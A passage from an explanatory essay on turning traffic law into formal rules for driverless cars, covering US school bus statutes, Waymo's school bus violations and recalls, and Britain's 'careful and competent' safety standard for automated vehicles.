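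The remaining group required common sense. One rule forbids an airline assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "please compensate me".

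## Stopping for school buses: a precise rule that robotaxis still broke

Unlike most of the driving rules so far, the American rule on school buses contains hardly any vague terms such as "safely" or "as quickly as conditions permit". When a school bus stops to let children on or off, its driver switches on flashing red lights and usually extends a stop sign on an arm, and drivers nearby must stop and wait. Waymo's driverless taxis have still driven past stopped school buses many times in Atlanta and Austin.

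### The Texas rule as a formula

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* applies to anyone who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped on the highway for a student. If the bus is showing its visual signal, the driver must stop before reaching it. The driver may continue once the bus moves off, the signal goes off or the bus driver waves the vehicle on. With x for the approaching vehicle and b for the bus:

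MustWait(x, b) ↔ SchoolBus(b) ∧ StoppedForStudent(b) ∧ SignalOn(b) ∧ ¬WavedOn(x, b) ∧ ¬Exempt(x, b)

always ( MustWait(x, b) → ¬Reaches(x, b) )

Reaches is true at the moment x draws level with the bus. The three events that release a driver need no separate rule, because each makes one of the conditions for MustWait false. The formula is slightly too lenient, since a car that crept forward without ever stopping would satisfy it if the lights went off before the car reached the bus. To write a stricter version, someone would have to decide whether a driver who is still braking when the lights go off must finish stopping.

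The exemption is for divided roads:

Exempt(x, b) ↔ SeparateRoadways ∧ ( OnOtherRoadway(x, b) ∨ ( ControlledAccess ∧ InLoadingZone(b) ∧ NoPedestrianCrossing ) )

On a highway with separate roadways, a driver need not stop for a school bus on the other roadway. On a controlled-access highway, such as a motorway, a driver need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. Texas law says roadways are separate if they are divided by a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier or a clearly indicated section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone does not count. The exceptions are few and fully listed, so a programmer can write them into the rule's condition and doesn't need to rank one rule above another.

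### The same bus in other states

The Georgia Code's *Duty of driver of vehicle meeting or overtaking school bus* (2023) and the Code of Virginia's *Passing a stopped school bus* are about as exact as the corresponding Texas section, but they need different formulas.

| | Texas | Georgia | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers must stop if | the bus has stopped for a student and its signal is on | the bus has stopped and its signals are on | the bus has stopped to let passengers on or off |
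| They may go when | the bus moves, the signal goes off or the bus driver waves them on | the bus moves or the signals go off | everyone is clear of the road and the bus is moving |
| What divides a road | a space closed to vehicles, a barrier or a section built to impede traffic | a grass median, an unpaved area or a barrier | an unpaved area or a barrier |

If a bus driver switches the lights off while a child is still crossing, the school bus rule no longer requires drivers in Texas or Georgia to wait, though they must still avoid the child. Drivers in Virginia must keep waiting, because Virginia treats an active signal only as evidence that the bus has stopped for passengers. SignalOn would therefore not appear in Virginia's formula.

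Georgia changed its exemption twice within a year. In 2018 the Georgia General Assembly extended it to "a highway divided by a turn lane". According to School Transportation News' *New Georgia Law Changes Definition of Illegal School Bus Passing*, a Senate committee had approved those words in a 25-second hearing. A lawyer for the legislature advised that the new words would not seem to change the law. The Georgia Attorney General's *Unofficial Opinion U2018-2* (2018) concluded that they did change it, and that oncoming drivers no longer had to stop on such roads. It reasoned that legislators presumably add words for a reason. The General Assembly reversed the change in February 2019 with *Senate Bill 25* (2019). Under that Act, courts judge each violation by the wording in force when it happened. SeparateRoadways therefore needs arguments for the state and the date as well as the road.

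### The missing "at"

Virginia's rule once failed in court because of a missing word. Until 2011, the law treated as reckless any driver who "fails to stop, when approaching from any direction, any school bus" that had stopped for children. In 2010 a Fairfax County judge, Marcus Williams, acquitted John Mendez, who had driven past a bus with its lights flashing and its stop sign out. ABA Journal's *Amended Law Drops 'At,' Resulting in Acquittal* reports that a 1970 amendment had dropped the word "at", so the law literally required drivers to stop school buses rather than stop at them. The judge said Mendez could "only be guilty if he failed to stop any school bus" and saw no evidence that he had.

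The missing word changed the number of arguments the predicate takes. The intended predicate is Stops(x), which is about the driver's own vehicle, but the judge read it as Stops(x, b), something the driver does to the bus. Even that reading doesn't clearly lead to an acquittal. Mendez did not stop the bus, so ¬Stops(x, b) was true of him, as it was of every other driver who approached it. A commenter on Language Log's *Acquitted by heavy noun phrase shift?* made much the same point. The judge presumably thought that nobody can fail to stop a bus that is already stationary.

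The old wording also had a sensible reading. Allen Browne, whose analysis Language Log found persuasive, read "any school bus" as the object of "approaching", so its only errors were two misplaced commas. The county's chief prosecutor argued afterwards that courts must avoid absurd interpretations.

The legislature's intent was probably clear to almost everyone. A programmer who formalised the old text would almost certainly have written Stops(x), and the program would have classified Mendez as guilty. That result would have matched the law's purpose but contradicted the court's ruling.

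In *School Bus Fix Moves Towards Passage*, Surovell (2011), a state legislator, writes that he heard about the error from a defence lawyer and delayed introducing his bill to avoid publicising the loophole. The acquittal made the news anyway, and by February bus drivers were reporting more motorists driving past them. A month later, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 325* (2011) fixed the grammar by requiring a driver to "stop such vehicle".

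### The Waymo incidents

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and turned left around its front. The car passed close to students getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October and described the incident in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, reports that schools in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by late November. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

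Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December 2025 for the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed the fix in all of them between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), links 12 traffic citations to the fault and reports no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

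The violations continued, and Austin's schools had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Federal investigators later looked into another from 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

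Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quotes that reply in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) and stresses that a recall query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, though it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

Both sides' figures are weaker evidence than they may seem. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, but almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had fallen, and NHTSA keeps the total confidential. NHTSA had also asked Waymo about every alleged case, including cars that passed a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend, so some of the incidents may not have broken a state law. But a lack of citations doesn't prove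 that the cars complied. The first event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and schools close for much of the summer.

### Which part failed

A car can break a clear rule because its programmers encoded the rule wrongly, because a person or system misjudged whether a predicate such as SignalOn was true, or because another instruction took precedence. The public evidence mainly supports the last explanation for the faults behind the 2025 recall.

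Waymo designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In the recall report, it explained that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. In the notation for conflicting rules, with F for a prohibition and O for an obligation:

r1: MustWait ⇒ F Proceed

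r2: Impeding ⇒ O Proceed

The software in effect ranked r2 above r1, and the fix reversed the order. Waymo described the software's behaviour but not its code, so it may not contain separate rules like these.

A misjudged predicate also contributed to the violations. The software already contained the instruction about priority vehicles, but the violations started only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. It then sometimes judged Impeding to be true while the car was rightly waiting for a school bus. The bad ranking had done no harm that Waymo knew of until these two conditions began to occur together. Road tests before August could easily have missed the bad ranking, but a check for rules with incompatible duties might have found it.

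The best-documented incident after the fix had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The road was undivided, with a left-turn lane between the two directions, so the exemption did not apply and the law required the car to wait.

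The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. SchoolBus and SignalOn were both true, but the question combined them, so we can't tell from the answer which one the agent got wrong. Asking a person is a standard way to treat a vague word, but this agent gave the wrong answer even though there was nothing vague to decide.

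The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered as they did. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. This one incident also can't explain the other violations after the fix, and it is still unclear how many of them involved remote staff, a missed signal or a remaining fault in the priorities. More than one cause is plausible, since the report on Waymo's later recall over construction zones, published by NHTSA (2026), names both wrong priorities and a failure to recognise the zone.

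### Defining a signal and detecting it

SignalOn is easy to define, but a court can determine its value more easily than an approaching car can. Georgia lets authorities fine drivers based on recordings from school bus cameras. These recordings must include a symbol showing whether the lights and stop arm are active, so the court gets the predicate's value from the bus itself. An approaching car has to work it out from camera images, sometimes from a poor angle. In Atlanta, the car came out on the side of the bus opposite the stop arm, so the bus may have hidden the arm.

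Some definitions depend on facts that a driver cannot see. Virginia counts a vehicle as a school bus only if it is yellow and has "School Bus" in large black letters on both the front and the rear. Another Language Log reader remembered a driving-class quiz, based on a similar definition in Ohio, that asked whether to stop for a yellow bus with the words on its front. The reader answered no, because the back might be blank, and the teacher marked the answer wrong. A sensible driver assumes that the parts of the bus out of view also fit the definition, and a driverless car must do the same.

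There is less evidence that Waymo encoded the rule itself wrongly. Its cars often stopped before driving on, which suggests that the software included the duty to stop in some form. The Atlanta incident leaves some doubt, because Georgia's law covers vehicles that meet or overtake a bus "from either direction", while Virginia's covers an approach "from any direction". A programmer who took "either direction" to mean the two directions of travel on the bus's road would have left out a car turning in from a side street. No public evidence shows whether Waymo did this.

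The clear definition helped people identify violations. Austin's schools could document them from video, and Waymo accepted in its recall report that its cars had moved when they should have stayed stopped. But to comply, a car must also judge every condition correctly and give the rule priority over its other instructions. Human drivers don't reliably comply either. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting.

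Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, School Transportation News reported. This rule would be much harder to break than the one on stopping for buses, because a car needs only a clock to follow it. But it would mean losing more than eight hours of service each school day, and Waymo did not agree to it.

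## Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard

American states specify in detail when a driver must wait for a school bus, but the British Parliament set a broad safety standard for driverless cars. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act leaves the meaning of "careful and competent" to the statement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

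The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport, in *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, and the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below it. Courts apply this test to driving that has already happened, but under the 2024 Act it must be applied in advance, to a vehicle that may never have carried a passenger in Britain.

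### Three candidates

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, they proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
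- overall, safer than the average human driver

The last is the easiest to formalise, because it compares two rates:

CrashesPerMile(automated) < CrashesPerMile(human)

But under an "overall" standard, gains for some people can offset losses for others. Suppose human drivers kill 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists over some distance, and automated vehicles would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 80, so the vehicles would pass, although twice as many cyclists would die. The fault-accident standard resembles the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but somebody still has to decide who was at fault. The "competent and careful" standard avoids both problems by comparing the vehicle with an imagined driver, but nobody had written down how that driver behaves.

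Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In January 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended that legislation require the minister to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful". Of those who responded to this proposal, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what the phrase meant. Parliament then put the phrase in the Act and left ministers to define it.

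### What people thought it meant

Ministers asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, which the Department for Transport summarised in another paper titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most people who described careful and competent driving listed behaviours, such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and obeying the law. A few replied that no definition was possible, because case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving and so can't provide one for careful driving either.

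Respondents also disagreed about how demanding the standard was. Some thought it was well above how the average driver drives, while others thought it so low that adopting it would mean accepting the current number of deaths. When the department asked what driving better than a careful and competent person would look like, many answers repeated behaviours people had already listed for the ordinary standard.

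The department also commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants often found the phrase "somewhat ambiguous". A Stirling driver complained that "there are 15 different opinions about what it means". Most people in the driver groups thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-driver group did. In Stirling, one non-driver wanted automated vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while others thought the phrase described roughly the average.

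Most participants still supported the benchmark, but only after the facilitators showed them a graph and they understood that it placed "careful and competent" driving above average driving. They may therefore have been endorsing the standard shown in the graph more than the phrase itself.

The researchers concluded that the phrase might work as a legal principle but was unlikely to be enough as a regulatory test. They recommended more measurable criteria, which should make clear that only the very best drivers meet the benchmark. The consultation paper sets a lower standard. It describes the standard as higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. A sober, attentive driver of ordinary skill would probably meet the consultation paper's standard but not the researchers'.

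### The ten draft principles

In June 2026 the government published a draft statement with ten principles. In short, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay in control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
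8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it operates

The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one.

The minister must have "particular regard" to the ten principles, so they are considerations to weigh, like the six criteria in the UN's Rabat test for incitement. Joining the principles with AND would therefore give the wrong test for authorisation. The draft also doesn't rank them, so it doesn't settle what a car should do when obeying a road marking conflicts with making way for an ambulance.

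The first principle looks the most suitable for logic:

always ∀r ( TrafficRule(r) ∧ Applies(r, x) → Complies(x, r) )

Programmers can write many of the individual rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, as the Munich group did for Germany. But traffic law also includes the offence of careless driving. To check that a vehicle complies with every traffic law, a program would need to know whether it drives like a competent and careful driver, which is what the principles were supposed to explain. The formula is also stricter than the Act. A vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low":

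Legal(x) ↔ P( x commits an infraction ) ≤ ε

The Act gives no value for ε and doesn't specify whether the risk is per mile, per journey or per year.

Under the third principle, a vehicle should take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid or minimise harm. A first attempt at a formula might be:

always ( Hazard(h) → eventually within t s ∃m ( Performs(x, m) ∧ Safe(m) ∧ Appropriate(m, h, context) ) )

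Here m is a manoeuvre. Defining "timely" requires a number for t, and there is at least one candidate. Some respondents wanted automated vehicles to react in less than 1.6 seconds, which they described as the time courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. But it isn't always clear when to start timing. If a ball rolls out between parked cars, a careful driver slows down before any child appears, and a very careful one may already have slowed down on seeing the parked cars.

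"Appropriate" is harder to formalise, because the right response depends on the context. A programmer could write rules for foreseen cases, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety supplies distances for the situations its designers modelled. But "contextually appropriate" also has to cover situations nobody anticipated, such as a loose horse or a flooded dip in the road.

Regulators can combine the two approaches by using an open standard for cases that exact rules don't cover. UN Regulation 157, in a copy hosted by the legal research service Lexploria, sets minimum following distances for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. At 60 km/h the system must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. The Munich group's parameters would give less than 6 metres at that speed. The system must also avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if it has at least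 0.72 seconds to detect the vehicle moving sideways and other conditions are met. In conditions that the numbers don't cover, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

### The argument over a number

Some people wanted the government to replace "careful and competent" with a statistic. Their suggestions included requiring vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, to match the safest few per cent of drivers, or to be ten times safer.

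The Department for Transport refused, saying that British trials and pilots are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also said there is no agreed benchmark, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. It added that collision figures arrive too late, because the minister must decide whether to authorise vehicles before they have driven widely.

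A simple calculation shows how serious the shortage of data is. If serious crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

P(no crash) = e^(−rm)

Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that is no safer still has a 37% chance of covering 10 million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% at about 30 million miles. To show that it is ten times safer than careful drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a serious crash.

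Large fleets can collect that much data. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than for human drivers in general. Under the tenth draft principle, however, any comparison should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Calculating a crash rate for those drivers would require removing all other drivers' crashes from the records and their miles from the total. Police can often establish that a driver in a crash was drunk, but it is much harder to find out how many miles distracted drivers cover without crashing.

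The industry body techUK argued that no single metric works for every vehicle in every setting, and that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics would be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones. The first point is fair, but the second seems too strong, because a fleet confined to one city can be compared with human drivers on the same streets if it covers enough miles.

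There is still a good case for a numerical target. Industry respondents objected that a standard "higher than careful and competent" had no measurable meaning, and a target of half as many serious injuries per mile would give it one. Such a target might also increase public support. In a survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, and about three quarters were willing to use one that was much safer.

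With a number, the department could also test an assumption behind the draft. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be, as a group, as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle could behave well in every test and still crash more often in untested situations, which would eventually show up in its crash record.

The objection that results arrive too late applies only to authorisation. The Act also requires the minister to assess the whole fleet every year, and that assessment could use a numerical target once enough data exist. Some respondents similarly proposed judging vehicles on good engineering before deployment and comparing them with human drivers afterwards. The draft sets no target for the annual assessment either, beyond the two general aims in the Act.

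### Marking a car like a learner or an examiner

The government's alternative is to judge how a vehicle drives. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs British driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, have worked together on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, adapted from the framework DVSA uses to assess driving examiners. They intend to use the competencies first for pilot schemes and later to help decide on authorisation.

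DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes how the agency assesses people who want to become examiners. Candidates drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road and do one reversing manoeuvre. For about five minutes they also explain aloud what they see, how they are prioritising risks and how they plan to respond. The commentary helps an assessor distinguish a candidate who noticed a hazard from one who avoided it by luck. A vehicle's records might serve the same purpose, but the draft contains no principle on explainability. The department thinks other parts of the regulations deal with explainability better.

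The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, faced the same problem with automated lane keeping. The research organisation TNO helped it interpret the phrase. In TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), its technical lead, Esra van Dam, asks what a competent and careful driver means and how to measure it. According to the British consultation paper, RDW defines such a driver as one proficient enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors then compare the system's behaviour with human driving standards in several categories.

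This is a clever way to make a vague predicate usable, because RDW could find real drivers who fit the description. It could put 20 of them in a simulator, have a car cut in front of each one, and record when they brake. It would still have to decide whether the system must match the average of the 20 or only the slowest, but that is much easier than defining "careful".

The approach still relies on human judgement, though the examiners are trained. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, they observe a candidate's driving and assess it against set competencies, and the agency supervises them to keep their marking consistent. DVSA could test that consistency for automated vehicles by having two examiners mark the same drives and calculating Cohen's kappa.

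A bigger weakness is that a short drive reveals less about a machine than about a person. Someone who handles 45 minutes of mixed traffic well can usually cope with a junction they have never seen. A driverless car might complete the same route perfectly and then drive past a stopped school bus, because it makes different mistakes from a person. Some respondents worried that a vehicle could be consistently wrong in particular scenarios. A behavioural test therefore needs a drive and many simulated and staged scenarios, which people have to devise.

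Companies already have to meet this standard, although it has no definition. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires vehicles in pilots without a safety driver to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Officials check this mainly by reviewing a safety case, the applicant's structured, evidence-based argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

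### The position in December 2026

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government did not appear to have published its response by early December. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. The department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

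The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same words. As a general concept, it requires the systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A UN forum approved the text in June 2026, but it remains a draft until at least the end of January 2027. A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) therefore gave too early a date when it predicted that the regulation would enter into force in about a month.

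### Who gains from an open standard

An open-ended standard leaves developers unsure what will count as good enough. The minister may also use the principles when considering sanctions after a collision, so a company could learn only then that the authorities think its vehicle should have slowed down earlier. Hindsight could make that judgement harsh. Workshop participants who considered road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

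Developers seem less troubled by the standard's vagueness than one might expect. Several industry respondents opposed a higher standard or extra British requirements, and preferred to make their argument in the safety case for the UN regulation. An open standard lets them choose their own evidence. Members of the public were more likely to ask for precision, and distrusted information directly from manufacturers. If assessors accept weak safety cases, other road users will bear much of the resulting harm.

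The standard's main benefit is that it applies to situations nobody listed, which was also Hart's reason for leaving some decisions to officials. A company can't defend a car that drove into floodwater by saying that no rule mentioned floods. The principles are also fairly easy to correct. Once Parliament has approved the first version, a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, whereas Virginia took about 40 years to restore the missing "at" to its school bus law.

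Even without a full definition, regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their decisions with reasons. If they explained why one vehicle's response to a cyclist was appropriate and another's was not, developers could apply those reasons to similar cases. The exact part of the standard would then grow in the way Heydari and Leowald describe for court rulings.
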